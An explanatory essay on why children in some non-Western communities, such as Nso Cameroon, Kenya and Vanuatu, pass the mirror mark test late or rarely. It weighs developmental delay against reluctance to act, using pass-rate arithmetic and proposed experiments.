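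Those numbers limit how much obedience can explain. While 72 per cent of the Nso toddlers complied at once, 28 per cent did not, and only 3 per cent passed the mark test. Assuming that both figures count the same children, at least a quarter of the toddlers neither obeyed at once nor touched the mark, and eagerness to obey is a poor explanation for their behaviour. They may still have been unsure what was allowed. Leaving a mark alone when nobody has mentioned it is more like the food task than like fetching a cup when asked.

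The Costa Rican results don't settle the matter either. Keller expected a mixture of the two styles to speed up both abilities. If the benefits added up, Costa Rican toddlers should have done about as well as the Greeks at the mirror and about as well as the Nso at following instructions. Instead they scored between the two groups on both. Each kind of care could work in proportion to its amount, or it could be that the more a child learns to wait for instructions, the less likely she is to touch the mark.

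Comparing children within the same society can help separate these possibilities. Among 94 toddlers aged 17 to 22 months in two Brazilian cities, about half touched the mark. Their mothers valued independence and close ties to others about equally. The more a mother valued close ties, the more likely her child was to leave a box of toys alone when an adult asked. The mothers' goals showed no comparable link with the mark test. This supports Keller's view of self-regulation but not her view of self-recognition. However, mothers' questionnaire answers may be a poor guide to how fast they respond to a baby.

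In the same Brazilian sample, girls did better than boys on both tasks. If learning to hold back made children less likely to touch the mark, one would expect the girls, who were better at waiting, to do worse on the mirror test. But the mark was lipstick, which may have been more familiar to girls.

The University of Münster's *Self-development in different cultures*, a short summary of research by Keller's co-author Joscha Kärtner, describes cultural differences in the age at which the categorical self emerges, as assessed by both the mirror test and children's use of personal pronouns. Reluctance to touch a mark would not easily explain why a child starts saying "me" late, but the way adults talk might. When Keller recorded a Nso mother and her daughter discussing a visit to church, the mother said "we went" and "we ate", whereas a German mother asked her daughter where she had seen some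 dogs and how she had liked a birthday party. A child who hears less talk of "you" and "I" may use these pronouns later, regardless of what she knows about herself.

### City life, schooling and parenting

Keller chose Nso farmers and German middle-class families because they are near opposite ends of a range, so the two groups differ in many ways. In the study that filmed babies every week, the German families lived in Münster, a city of about 267,000 people, and the Nso families in Kikaikelaki, a village of about 1,500. The German mothers had 14.3 years of schooling on average and the Nso mothers 8.2. All 20 German babies were firstborn, compared with 10 of the 30 Nso babies. The researchers also filmed the two groups nine years apart, in 1993 and 2002.

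In Keller's theory, long schooling, late motherhood and small families shape what parents want for their children, and therefore how they treat them. A statistical correction for schooling would therefore remove part of the cause she is studying. But schooling could also affect mark test results in ways unrelated to face-to-face play. Children of educated parents in cities may be more used to strangers with toys and questions, and they may have more mirrors. Firstborns also have no older siblings competing for their mother's attention, regardless of what she believes about babies.

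Wealth alone may matter less. Family income did not affect the age at which children passed in the American maltreatment research mentioned earlier, although income varies much less within a Western sample than between Athens and a Cameroonian village.

Kärtner and colleagues partly separated these influences by testing both urban and rural toddlers in one country, India. According to Ross and colleagues' summary of the results, toddlers of 16 to 21 months passed more often in urban Germany and urban India than in rural India and rural Cameroon. The German mothers prioritised their children's autonomy, the rural Indian and Cameroonian mothers prioritised relatedness, and the urban Indian mothers wanted a mixture of the two.

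The Indian comparison rules out any explanation that treats a whole country as having one culture. The urban Indian toddlers did well, which also counts against a simple contrast between the West and everywhere else. The comparison cannot separate the effects of parenting from those of city life, because the urban and rural mothers differed in both.

According to Ross and colleagues, urban Indian toddlers performed much like urban German toddlers, even though the Indian mothers put less weight on autonomy. Pass rates in that study were more closely related to city life than to parental goals. Keller's earlier study found a difference between two urban groups. The Costa Rican and Greek families were both middle-class and well educated, yet the Costa Rican toddlers passed less often, as one would expect if parenting mattered beyond schooling and city life. Neither study isolates the effect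 of parenting, since families in San José and Athens, for example, presumably differ in other ways. Ross and colleagues later found lower pass rates in rural Zambia than in urban Turkey and urban Scotland, so most of the known gaps are still between urban and rural groups.

A project outline from Germany's national research funder, the DFG, describes how researchers planned to address two other explanations in the same kinds of places as Kärtner's study: Berlin, Delhi, a rural Nso area and rural Gujarat in western India. They would test toddlers once a week for six weeks, with separate groups starting at 18, 19, 20 and 21 months. They could then compare a 19-month-old at her first session with another who had started a month earlier and had already stood in front of the mirror four times. If the second child did better, practice with the mirror or the test would be a likely reason. If both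 did equally badly, unfamiliarity would be a poor explanation.

The outline also lists cultural norms about expressive behaviour as a possible influence on results. A child who has learned to show little in front of visitors might recognise herself and give no sign of it. If she became more expressive as the visitors grew familiar over repeated visits, her pass rate would rise just as it would if she were learning about mirrors. The weekly design therefore separates the effects of age from those of repetition more easily than it separates the possible effects of repetition from one another.

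Keller acknowledges a similar problem with false-belief tasks, which check whether a child understands that someone else can believe something untrue. Cameroonian children also did worse than German and Costa Rican children on these tasks. Keller writes that the tasks themselves contribute to the differences, because researchers developed them in Western laboratories based on Western views of the world, and she calls for tasks that take other views into account. The child version of the mark test also comes from Western laboratories, and its scoring favors toddlers who act on their own initiative in front of an adult they hardly know.

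## Children over two who do not touch the mark

Broesch and colleagues tested children in seven countries, and in one Kenyan community hardly any child up to age six passed the mark test. Most of the children in the study, as Ross and colleagues note, were over three, well past the age at which Western children pass. A delay of only some months, as suggested for toddlers in places like rural Cameroon, would not explain the Kenyan result, because four- and five-year-olds should then pass easily.

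### The seven-society study

An adult secretly put a sticker or piece of tape at the child's hairline, then let the child look into a mirror for 30 seconds. Nobody asked who was in the mirror or drew attention to the mark. Children who touched or removed the mark passed.

This test is shorter and simpler than most of those described so far. The touches that Edison counted as delayed recognition would have come too late here. There was also no tissue or request for help, which in Asendorpf's experiment gave an indifferent child a reason to act. But because the test uses no words, it needs no translation, and a child can't pass by having learned what to say at a mirror.

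The first experiment took place in Kenya, with 82 children aged 18 to 72 months. Two touched the mark, and the other 80 froze, meaning they stared at the mirror image without moving or speaking for more than two seconds. If the children's ages were spread evenly across that range, about 55 of them were over three, so the result cannot come only from toddlers who were too young to pass.

A foreign visitor in an unfamiliar place could make many children go quiet, so the researchers ran extra checks with a local experimenter and in a familiar home. The children still rarely touched the mark, which makes fear of strangers a less likely explanation. The checks are weaker evidence on whether the children felt free to act, because a local adult may have more authority over a child than a visitor does.

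In their second experiment, Broesch and colleagues tested 133 children aged 36 to 55 months in Fiji, Saint Lucia, Grenada and Peru, and compared them with children in the United States and Canada.

| Site | Setting | Children who touched the mark |
|---|---|---|
| United States | urban | 88% |
| Canada | rural | 77% |
| Saint Lucia | rural | 58% |
| Grenada | rural | about half |
| Peru | rural | about half |
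| Fiji | rural | 0 of 8 |

The Canadian children lived in the countryside and still touched the mark much more often than rural children elsewhere. Most of the toddler comparisons are between city and village children, so this is useful evidence that rural life alone does not produce the gap. However, rural Canadians have much in common with city dwellers in the United States, including having many mirrors.

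The North American pass rates are also lower than expected. Southgate (2026), in *How does the developing mind construct a self?*, writes that about half of Western children usually pass by 18 months and nearly all by 24 months. Yet 12 per cent of the American children and 23 per cent of the Canadians, all at least a year older than that, did not touch the sticker. Most of these children probably do recognise themselves in a mirror, so the simplified test evidently produces a fair number of false negatives even where children are used to mirrors and to adults playing odd games. It is therefore fairer to compare the 58 per cent pass rate in Saint Lucia with the Canadian rate of 77 per cent than with 100 per cent.

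None of the eight Fijian children touched the mark, which is the most striking result in the table but also the least certain. If three in ten children in that community would touch the mark, a group of eight would still include none who did about one time in 17. If half would, as in Peru, this would happen only once in 256 times. Passing is therefore probably less common in the Fijian community than in Peru, but eight children are too few to show that it is as rare as in Kenya.

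### Why a child might recognise herself and do nothing

Broesch and colleagues doubt that these children lack a self-concept. Their explanation is the compliance account, which has several steps:

1. The child recognises herself in the mirror.
2. She sees the sticker and knows that it is not usually there.
3. She concludes that an adult put it there, perhaps on purpose.
4. She has learned to follow adults' instructions and not to act on her own initiative in front of them.
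5. Nobody has told her what to do about the sticker, so she leaves it and waits.

The researchers offered this as speculation. Ross and colleagues describe the third step most clearly in their summary, where they write that children may ignore a mark if they infer that the experimenter put it there deliberately.

As evidence for the first step, Broesch's team pointed out that the children froze and did not greet their reflections as they might have greeted another child. The researchers had also seen mirrors in use, so mirrors were not wholly unfamiliar to the children. In a 2010 *Scientific American* report, *Kids (and Animals) Who Fail Classic Mirror Tests May Still Have Sense*, Broesch calls the freezing indirect evidence of self-awareness. The Kenyan children stood still and seemed deeply uncomfortable, which she took to mean that they knew they were looking at themselves.

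The fourth step is based on what the researchers knew about upbringing in these communities, where adults expect obedience. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, quotes them contrasting this with the "independence and self-initiative" that families in the industrial West tend to encourage. No direct evidence supports the second, third and fifth steps. Nobody asked the children whether they had noticed the sticker, where they thought it came from, or whether they believed they could take it off.

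Evidence that the Kenyan children recognised themselves only partly supports the compliance account. A five-year-old might recognise herself and notice the sticker but not care about it, or she might take it for a decoration. In either case, her result would be a false negative that had nothing to do with obedience.

A taboo on touching one's face is another possible explanation. A child who had learned such a rule would not touch a sticker on her forehead, whoever had put it there, but would have no reason to avoid one on her leg. A child who was waiting for permission would hesitate over both stickers, and an adult's permission should be enough for her to touch them. Broesch's team did not test for a rule about faces and put the mark only at the hairline, so their results cannot distinguish a taboo from compliance.

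The psychologist Robert Mitchell offered another explanation in Scientific American. He said that children in interdependent cultures learn from their earliest games how to be part of a group and that "they aren't supposed to look different", so the mark stuns them. This would explain well why the children froze, but it explains less well why they didn't touch the mark, since a child who is ashamed of looking different has a good reason to pull the sticker off. She might do so once the adults had left, but they stayed throughout the 30-second test.

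### What the freezing could mean

Two seconds is a low threshold for counting a child as frozen. The toddlers in Munich had to look at the mirror for that long just to complete the warm-up. A quiet child with an ordinary interest in her reflection would easily meet the threshold at some point in half a minute. The discomfort Broesch described is more revealing than the stillness, but it is an observer's impression and is not part of the definition.

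Freezing also does not separate the children who could plausibly recognise themselves from those who could not. The Kenyan sample included toddlers as young as 18 months, and all but two of the 82 children froze. If freezing were a reliable sign of self-recognition, nearly all the Kenyan toddlers would have recognised themselves at an age when only about half of Western toddlers pass. That is possible, but freezing more likely has different causes at different ages. A toddler might stare because she sees a strange child staring back, and a five-year-old because she sees herself with something stuck to her head.

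The lack of a greeting is open to similar doubt as evidence of self-recognition. A toddler who only stands and looks could be in the disputed wary phase that Amsterdam described, before she recognizes herself. The argument is stronger for older children. It would be very strange for a five-year-old who took her reflection for an unfamiliar child to spend half a minute close to it without speaking, smiling or looking behind the glass.

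The researchers cite the use of mirrors in these communities as a reason to think that the children understood them. But according to The Psychologist, they also name the children's relative lack of familiarity with mirrors as another possible factor in the results. An unfamiliar mirror could make a child freeze, as the terror of the Biami adults suggests. Still, unfamiliarity alone seems unlikely to explain why nearly all the children up to the age of six did not pass, since Bedouin toddlers with no experience of mirrors passed at the usual age.

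Familiarity may also matter less directly. Scientific American describes a common game in Western homes, in which a parent points at the mirror and asks, "Who's that? Is that you?" A child who has played this for years knows what adults want when they put her in front of a mirror and watch. A child who has only seen people use mirrors to shave or do their hair may be baffled by the same situation, even if she recognizes her own face. She would then be unsure what to do because she hasn't practiced the game, even if she is no more obedient than a Canadian child.

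### What the seven-society study left out

Broesch's team did not measure compliance, so the differences among the non-Western sites are hard to interpret. About half the children in Grenada and Peru touched the mark, and almost none in Kenya did. If obedience explains that difference, we would expect Kenyan parents to demand much more of it than Peruvian parents, but the study has no figures on what parents at any site demanded.

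Grenada, Peru and Saint Lucia would have been the best places to test whether more obedient children were the ones who left the sticker alone, because about as many children there touched the mark as did not. The researchers could have given both groups a simple task, such as waiting beside a box that an adult had told them not to open. This comparison would have been useless in Kenya, where only two children passed.

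Ross and colleagues object that the procedure and the children's ages were both unusual, so it is hard to say what the study means for the standard test with infants. This is a fair objection to using the Kenyan result to explain why Nso toddlers fail. It does less to weaken the comparison between countries, because children in every country got the same short test and most North Americans passed it.

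The procedure could still have widened the gap. Suppose Kenyan children typically need a minute to get used to the situation before they dare move, and Canadian children need ten seconds. In a 30-second test, almost all the Canadian children and almost none of the Kenyan children would then touch the mark, because of a difference in hesitation. A longer session, or a sentence of encouragement at the end, would show whether the children were slow to act or did not intend to act.

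The study also had no control task, such as a second sticker on the back of the child's hand, to show whether the children felt free to remove stickers.

### Passing by the age of three in Vanuatu

The two explanations led to different expectations about older children, as *Scientific American* reported. Broesch thought that the test largely fails in these cultures and that the children were unlikely ever to pass it, while Keller had assumed that they would pass in time. Researchers have to test children over two to find out who is right, and Petrović and colleagues did this in rural Vanuatu. They note that earlier work in comparable small-scale communities reported only low pass rates between 18 and 24 months.

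Of the 56 children, 16 (29 per cent) passed. The overall rate is not very informative because it includes many children who were too young. No child younger than 24 months passed. If the children's ages were evenly distributed, about 36 of them were at least that old, and the 16 who passed would make up about 44 per cent of that group. The pass rate kept rising through the third year, and the researchers describe the pattern as stable by 36 months.

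So in this community Keller's expectation was correct. The result also counts against at least the simplest form of the compliance account. A three-year-old in a village that values obedience has had more training in it than a two-year-old, and if such training stopped children from touching the mark, the pass rate should stay flat or fall with age. The account could still be right if children became bolder with visitors over the same months, or better at guessing what an adult would mind, but it gives no reason to expect the rise.

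#### The mark on the leg

Petrović and colleagues found that children who did well on the leg test, which Nielsen and colleagues had used with Western toddlers, also tended to do well on the face test. This makes a rule against touching faces a less plausible explanation, since children following such a rule should clean their legs but leave their faces alone.

A correlation between the face and leg tests shows only that the same children tended to do better on both. It would appear even if every child found the leg test easier, so it does not settle whether children are more reluctant to touch a mark on the face. The leg test is also poor at distinguishing children who do not recognize themselves from those who do but think the sticker is for the adult to deal with, because both will leave the mark alone wherever it is.

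#### Embarrassment and grooming

The researchers also recorded whether children became embarrassed or groomed themselves in front of the mirror without prompting. They treated both as further signs of objective self-awareness, and children who passed the mark test showed more of both.

Embarrassment was associated with passing the test, which is more of a problem for the compliance account than the leg result is. If many of the children who left the mark alone had recognised themselves, they should have looked embarrassed too, and probably more so than the children who readily touched it.

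Grooming is weaker evidence on this point. A child who feels free to fix her hair in front of an adult probably also feels free to take a mark off her face, so boldness could account for both. Age could also contribute to all of these correlations. A child of 35 months is more likely than one of 18 months to touch a mark on her face, touch one on her leg and be embarrassed by her reflection, so the three will tend to occur together in a sample that covers both ages, even if they have separate causes. The correlations would be much stronger evidence if they held among children of the same age.

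#### Two reasons to believe in a real delay

A doctoral thesis by Cebioglu (2019), the source of the wide gap between Canadian and Vanuatu toddlers described in the last section, supports the same conclusion. She examined whether the Vanuatu toddlers lacked the motivation to touch a mark, did not understand how mirrors correspond to the world, or had trouble with representational thinking, and concluded that none of these explained their low rate of touching it. Broesch supervised the thesis, and Cebioglu later worked on Petrović's study. A researcher can evidently take the compliance account seriously for older children in Kenya and still think that toddlers in Vanuatu fail because they do not yet recognise themselves.

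Cebioglu found that the best predictor of passing was how much a mother imitated her child while they played with toys. She found the same link among Canadian children of 15 to 21 months from a range of cultural backgrounds, after controlling for the children's temperament. Because these families all lived in the same urban Canadian environment, the second result is less likely to reflect differences in what the mark test means across societies. It does not prove that imitation speeds up self-recognition, since mothers may imitate children who are already more responsive.

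Southgate also suggests that children who pass late, in Vanuatu among other places, may acquire a concept of self later, and she links this to how much eye contact babies get. She proposes that being looked at changes babies' heart rate, and that this unexpected change makes them notice their own bodily state, so they come to associate a direct look with that feeling. Towards their first birthday, babies also learn that people's looks are directed at something. When someone looks at them, they search for the target of the look, and the feeling serves as that target. This would be their first, very limited idea of themselves, and babies who get less eye contact should form it later.

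Southgate's paper proposes a theory and reports no new experiment. Because she regards eye contact as nearly universal in human care, her theory explains why some children pass the mark test later than others. It easily accounts for a lag of nine or twelve months in Vanuatu, but not for a lag of four years in Kenya.

### Why not in Kenya by the age of six?

Chance cannot explain the difference between the two communities. If half of the Kenyan children over three normally touched the mark, about 27 of them should have done so, but only two Kenyan children of any age did.

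A longer delay in Kenya is also hard to believe, because it would mean that children there start recognizing themselves in a mirror at least four years after most Western children and three years after children in Vanuatu. Bedouin toddlers without mirrors can recognize themselves, so it would be very surprising if Kenyan five-year-olds who were otherwise developing normally could not. Most of the older Kenyan children probably recognized themselves but did not touch the mark. Even if the developmental account is right about toddlers, it does not explain these older children's results.

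The procedure is an obvious possible cause. Petrović and colleagues assessed how children engaged with the mirror and added a second test, and they stress that adjustments to the procedure matter when researchers take the mark test to a new culture. The Kenyan test used a sticker and lasted half a minute. If the short test was the cause, older Kenyan children should do far better under the conditions used in Vanuatu. But about half the children in Grenada and Peru passed the short test, so it would have to be a particular problem for children in Kenya, and that would still need explaining.

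Adults in the Kenyan community may have expected more restraint from children than adults in Vanuatu do. If so, the pass rate in Kenya could have stayed near zero because the youngest children did not yet recognise themselves, and the older ones, who did, had already learned to leave an adult's sticker alone. This would fit all the numbers, but the fit is weak evidence because two explanations together can fit almost any pattern of failure. Nobody has compared how much restraint adults expect in the two places.

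The Kenyan results also group together children from 18 months to six years, and the two explanations differ most on how children's behavior should change with age. On the combined view, toddlers should stare at the reflection as they would at another child, while five-year-olds should glance from the sticker to the adult, as children do when they want to know whether something is allowed. The researchers' definition of freezing covers the toddlers' stare but not the glance at the adult.

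## Attempts to tell failure to recognise from reluctance to act

Three quantities decide how many children in a group pass the mark test. Let *p* be the share of children who recognise themselves in the mirror, *s* the chance that such a child touches the mark, and *f* the chance that any other child touches it, by accident or by a lucky guess. Then

pass rate = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Where few children pass, the developmental account puts this down to a low *p* and the compliance account to a low *s*.

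In Kenya, 2 of 82 children (2.4 per cent) touched the mark. If children who do not recognise themselves never touch it (*f* = 0), the result could mean that just under 3 per cent recognised themselves (*p* just under 0.03) and 88 per cent of those acted on it (*s* = 0.88). That value of *s* comes from the American children in the same study, 88 per cent of whom touched the mark, and assumes that they all recognised themselves. The result fits equally well if all the Kenyan children recognised themselves (*p* = 1) and about one in forty acted on it (*s* = 0.024). If *f* is not zero, it could also mean that none of them recognised themselves (*p* = 0) and about one in forty happened to touch the hairline during the half-minute.

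How much one failure reveals about one child also depends on *s*. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure beforehand that a particular five-year-old recognises herself, and the girl then leaves the mark alone. With *f* at zero, Bayes' rule gives the new level of confidence as

0.9(1 − *s*) / [0.9(1 − *s*) + 0.1]

Suppose an observer is 0.90 confident that a child can recognise themselves, and the child then fails the mark test. How far that confidence should fall depends on *s*, the probability that a child who recognises themselves passes. If *s* is 0.88, confidence falls to 0.52. If *s* is 0.024, it stays at 0.90, because nearly all children fail whether they recognise themselves or not.

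Testing the girl again helps only if her hesitation varies from day to day. If *s* is 0.88 on each test regardless of the previous result, a second failure would lower confidence that she recognises herself to 0.11. But a child who has learned never to touch what an adult has put on her will leave the mark alone at every visit, so a second failure provides almost no further evidence.

Researchers therefore cannot separate *p* from *s* using pass rates alone. They can learn more by testing the same children, or similar groups from one community, under two conditions that differ only in how free or eager the children feel to act. The share who recognise themselves, *p*, is then the same in both conditions. If *f* is close to zero, *p* cancels out, and the ratio of the two pass rates equals the ratio of the two values of *s*.

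### What prompting changes

The tissue experiment by Asendorpf and colleagues allows this calculation for 18-month-olds in Munich. Of the 56 children in the prompted group, 25 touched the mark before the experimenter offered the tissue, and 9 more did so afterwards. If only those 34 recognised themselves, *s* without the offer was 25/34, or 0.74. Another six children studied their reflection but did nothing even after the offer. If they also recognised themselves, *s* was 25/40, or 0.63.

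Between a quarter and three eighths of the Munich toddlers who recognised themselves may have needed prompting to pass. If the proportion of self-recognising children who pass, *s*, is 0.74, a single failure would lower someone's confidence that a child recognises itself from 0.90 to 0.70, a much smaller drop than one would expect from a test that psychologists treat as the standard.

Before offering the tissue, the experimenter had tried a milder hint. When the child came back to the mirror, the experimenter said "Oh, look, there is a mark!", up to three times if necessary, without pointing at anything. The share of children who touched the mark at this stage was the same as in the classic group, where nobody mentioned a mark. The extra nine children touched it only after the request for help. Perhaps they had noticed the mark all along and had no reason to remove it, or perhaps they were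 waiting for permission. The request gave them both a reason and permission, so the experiment can't show which they had lacked.

A prompt can also lead children who do not recognise themselves to pass, which raises *f* in the formula. Asendorpf's team had a separate measure that helps to check for this. An unfamiliar adult played with one of a pair of toys, offered the other to the child and kept playing. The researchers timed how long the child joined in by doing the same thing. They expected long spells of joint play to require some grasp of the other person's point of view, which in their theory develops together with self-recognition.

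Children scored as not recognising themselves joined in for about 6 seconds in total, compared with about 14 seconds for those who had touched the mark without the tissue. The nine who had needed the tissue averaged about 19 seconds, so they resembled the children who recognised themselves. But their times varied so much that one or two keen imitators could have produced the high average.

The same ambiguity appears among the children in Munich. Of those with a clear result, 78 per cent of the girls and 54 per cent of the boys counted as recognising themselves. Girls may recognise themselves earlier, or boys may care less about a dirty face. A difference between children in a city and children in a village on another continent is bound to be even harder to interpret.

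Bard and colleagues also compared prompted with spontaneous responses, though in a very small sample. Help from the mother seemed to improve the infants' results, perhaps because it led them to say a name they had often practised. If so, the help raised *f* but left *s* unchanged, because saying her name does not make a child more willing to touch her face. Estimating *s* requires a prompt for an action, like the one used in Munich.

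Bard and colleagues' result for open marking bears on a different step of the compliance account, the child's inference that an adult put the mark there on purpose. A child who watches an adult apply the mark does not need to infer this, so if the thought of the adult's intention holds children back, open marking should lower the pass rate. Bard and colleagues report that it did not raise the rate, which is consistent with either no effect or a somewhat lower rate. They also tested so few infants that a modest drop would have been hard to detect.

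Morin (2023), in *The Self Course*, suggests that mothers in collectivist cultures may ask their children fewer questions such as "Who's there in the mirror?". He adds that these children may be unsure what response is acceptable and so refrain from looking at or touching themselves. In his view, they may recognise themselves but grow up in surroundings that prepare them less well for the test.

The part about looking does not fit Kenya, where 80 of the 82 children stared at the mirror. The part about mothers' questions could fit either account, because such questions may teach a toddler sooner that the face is hers, which would raise *p*, or only make her familiar with the mirror game, which would raise *s*. Morin applies the same explanations to toddlers in Vanuatu and to Kenyan children as old as six, although children are far more likely to lack self-recognition at 20 months than at five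 years.

### Marking the adults too

Rochat, Broesch and Jayne (2012) changed the social meaning of the mark in a study of 86 children aged 14 to 52 months. In the usual condition, only the child had a sticker on the forehead. In the other, the adults in the room had one too, so a child who saw her own sticker in the mirror may have concluded that wearing one was normal.

Similar numbers of children passed in both conditions, but those surrounded by marked adults hesitated more. The marks on the adults' foreheads could not change whether a child recognised herself, so the hesitation must have come from how the children interpreted the situation. This is direct evidence for one part of the compliance account, that children who can recognise themselves take other people into account before they deal with the mark.

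It is also evidence that hesitating children usually go on to touch the mark. But the social pressure in the experiment was mild. Nobody had forbidden anything, and wearing a sticker that everyone else is wearing is different from apparently being singled out by an adult to wear one. The experiment could also have missed small differences in pass rate. If about half of the children were in each condition, the rates would have had to differ by around 20 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

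Children who hesitate in this way can fail the test if researchers remove the mirror after 30 seconds, as they did in the seven-society study. The extra hesitation is therefore more relevant to Kenya than the equal pass rates might suggest.

Some children may also have wanted to look like the adults. In *Understanding the self in relation to others*, Kampis, Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues found that infants of 16 to 26 months who saw a sticker on a parent's face would put one on their own. A child who wanted to match the adults would have a reason to keep the sticker on her forehead that had nothing to do with fear or obedience. She would still fail the test, which would lower *s* in the same way.

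### Toddlers in Vanuatu and urban Canada

Cebioglu's doctoral thesis (2019) is the most thorough attempt to find out why toddlers in a small-scale society fail the mark test. She and Broesch published parts of it as a journal article in 2021. The first of the thesis's three studies produced the pass rates given earlier for infants aged 18 to 22 months, which were 68 per cent in urban Canada and 7 per cent in rural Vanuatu.

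If the same proportion of infants recognised themselves in Vanuatu and Canada, reluctance must have stopped about nine in ten of the infants in Vanuatu who would otherwise have passed, because the pass rate there was only about a tenth of Canada's (7/68 is 0.10). In Munich, lack of a prompt stopped roughly a quarter to three eighths. Reluctance could be much stronger in Vanuatu, but it ought to show up elsewhere in the children's behaviour.

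Cebioglu considered three explanations for the low rate that do not involve the development of the self, and none accounted for it.

The infants might not have been interested in touching a mark, or might have been afraid to. The usual control is a mark that the child can see without a mirror, for example on her arm. It limits how much of the difference a general reluctance to touch marks can explain. If, say, seven in ten infants in Vanuatu removed a mark from the arm and all the Canadians did, this reluctance would lower the Canadian rate on the mirror test from 68 per cent to about 48, still far above the 7 per cent in Vanuatu.

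The control would not detect a reluctance that arises only in front of the mirror. Petrović's leg test covers that possibility better, but a child who does not recognise herself will also fail it.

An infant who has rarely seen a mirror may not know that its reflections correspond to things in the room. Researchers usually check this by making an object appear in the mirror and seeing whether the infant turns round to find it. If she does, unfamiliarity with mirrors is a less likely reason for her failing the mark test.

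But Edison's toddlers showed that locating a toy and finding a mark do not always go together. An infant might learn to turn towards a reflected toy and still be unable to use the reflection to guide her hand to her face. This kind of control separates inexperience with mirrors from the lack of an idea of oneself as reasons for a low *p*, but it does not test for reluctance.

Asendorpf and colleagues explain why representational thinking might matter for the mark test. A child can see her reflection but cannot see her face directly, so she has to connect the image with a mental model of herself. They call such a model a secondary representation, meaning a thought about something other than the situation as she perceives it at that moment. Children need the same capacity to think about the past or to pretend. If infants in Vanuatu were slower to develop it, they would pass the test later for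 a reason not specific to the self.

Pretend play is a common way to measure the capacity. An infant who drinks from an empty cup represents tea that is not there. But pretending also depends on custom, since some families buy toy cups and join in the game while others leave play to the children. Similar scores in two places would be good evidence against a general delay, but lower scores in one place would be hard to interpret because, like low scores on the mark test, they could reflect custom instead.

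Together, the controls make three explanations for the 7 per cent less likely: a general lack of interest in marks, a misunderstanding of mirrors and slow overall development. Only the control for motivation addresses the compliance account, and it is weakest against the claim that a child leaves alone a mark an adult has secretly put on her face.

#### Why a mother's imitation might matter

Cebioglu measured several aspects of mothers' and infants' behaviour, and a mother's imitation of her infant best predicted a pass. The best of several predictors tends to look stronger than it is, because chance partly determines which one ranks first. Her second study guards against this, because she found the link again in a new Canadian sample after allowing for temperament.

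The obvious reading is that imitation raises *p*, by showing an infant what her own movements look like.

Imitation could also raise *s*. A mother who copies her infant lets the infant lead. After months of this, the infant may expect adults to be pleased when she acts on her own initiative, and so reach for the mark sooner. Controlling for temperament accounts for inborn boldness but not for boldness learned this way. The link between imitation and passing is therefore weaker evidence for the developmental account than it first appears. Cebioglu could have distinguished the two explanations by checking whether the infants of imitating mothers were also quicker to remove a mark from the arm, which would be a sign of boldness.

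In her third study, Cebioglu recorded what mothers said to children of 18 to 28 months during free play. Canadian mothers referred to what their children wanted or felt more often than mothers in Vanuatu did. They also connected these wants and feelings more often with what the children did and saw, and talked more about past events. Keller found similar differences between German and Nso mothers. A child who often hears that she wanted the ball, and that she had been to the beach, has more material for forming an idea of herself.

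Such talk could explain a later start in Vanuatu, but this study compared mothers from two societies that differ in many other ways. To connect the talk with self-recognition, researchers would need to find that children who hear more of it pass the mark test earlier than others in the same village.

### One explanation for toddlers and another for older children

Both *p* and *s* may vary with place and age. The evidence from Vanuatu favours a low *p* among toddlers. Petrović and colleagues found that the pass rate there rises through the third year, when further training in obedience should, if anything, lower *s*, so a later rise in *p* is the simpler explanation.

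The results for the older children in Kenya, by contrast, point to reluctance to act. About 55 of the Kenyan children were over three. Even if both of the Kenyan children who touched the mark were in this group, the true pass rate at that age is unlikely to be above one in eight, allowing for chance. Rural Canadian children touched the sticker 77 per cent of the time in the same short test. If Kenyan children who recognised themselves had been just as ready to touch it, at most 16 per cent of those over three could have recognised themselves. That is very unlikely for healthy four- and five-year-olds, so *s*, the chance that a child who recognises themselves will touch the mark, must have been much lower in Kenya than in Canada.

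A low *s* is not yet the compliance account, since indifference, bafflement or the short test could produce it as well as obedience.

Grenada and Peru lie between these cases. About half of the three- and four-year-olds there touched the mark. Perhaps all the children recognised themselves and half held back, or perhaps they were as ready to act as the Canadians and about 65 per cent recognised themselves (0.65 × 0.77 is 0.50). Even within one village, some children could be unable to recognise themselves while others are able but unwilling to act. For the toddlers in rural Cameroon, where 3 per cent passed, nobody has a good estimate of *s*. The Vanuatu results are a guide only if the two places are alike in relevant ways.

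### Tests that could separate the two

#### Permission

The most direct test is to tell the child that she may remove the mark, which researchers have seldom done outside the West. After an ordinary test, an adult she trusts could say that there is something on her face and that she can take it off. If most of the Kenyan five-year-olds then reached straight for the sticker, they must already have been able to use the reflection, since being told about a mark cannot teach a child to recognise herself.

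A child who hears about something on her face may pat around until she finds it, without using the mirror. To control for this, the researchers could give another group from the same village the same permission with the mirror covered. Only the difference between the two groups would count as evidence of self-recognition. They could also leave out the word "your", as the experimenter in Munich did when she asked for help to clean "the face". A child who takes the reflection for somebody else might then wipe the glass, which would be far more informative than standing still.

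Obedience may keep a child from acting in the standard test, but it makes the child more likely to respond to a request in a way that researchers can interpret. Most Nso toddlers did what their mothers asked at once, so a request from the mother should get most of them to respond, either to their own face or to the mirror.

Different instructions could also help distinguish children who are waiting for permission to touch the mark from those who do not care about it. "You may touch your face if you like" gives only permission, while "Let's make the face clean" also gives a reason. Children who respond to the first instruction were waiting for permission, while those who respond only to the second probably did not care about the mark.

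#### No adults in the room

If the compliance account is right, or if the mark embarrasses children in front of others, as Mitchell suggests, more children should touch it when nobody is watching. To test this, an experimenter could leave on a pretext while a camera keeps recording.

There is some reason to expect an audience to affect infants of the relevant age. In the thesis *Infant's Emerging Sensitivity to Others' Evaluation*, 49 infants aged 14 to 24 months played differently with a new toy, and showed more embarrassment, when the experimenter paid attention to them. The effect depended on whether and how an infant had passed the mark test. If infants who recognise themselves respond most to being watched, the adult's presence will lower *s*, mainly among the children the test is supposed to identify.

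The second study in the thesis makes this less certain. An experimenter showed 51 infants aged 20 months how a remote control could make a toy do something good or something bad. The infants chose the good result more often when the experimenter was attentive, but this effect did not differ between infants who had passed the mark test and those who had failed, once the analysis controlled for age. Concern about what adults think may therefore develop partly independently of self-recognition.

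Leaving the child alone in the room would help more with older children than with toddlers, who may cry or go looking for their mothers. Failure in an empty room would not refute the compliance account either, because a well-behaved five-year-old knows that the adult will come back and see that the sticker is gone. Keller tested for this kind of restraint when she left toddlers alone with food they were not allowed to touch.

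#### Another kind of mark

The sticker used in Kenya was an unfamiliar object that could hardly have got onto a child's hairline by accident. A smear of flour or mud after a game would look accidental, so the child would have no reason to think an adult wanted it left there. In many families, she would also know that people wash such things off. Researchers would first have to find out what children in the community usually do about dirt on their faces, perhaps by watching whether they wipe it off when another child points it out.

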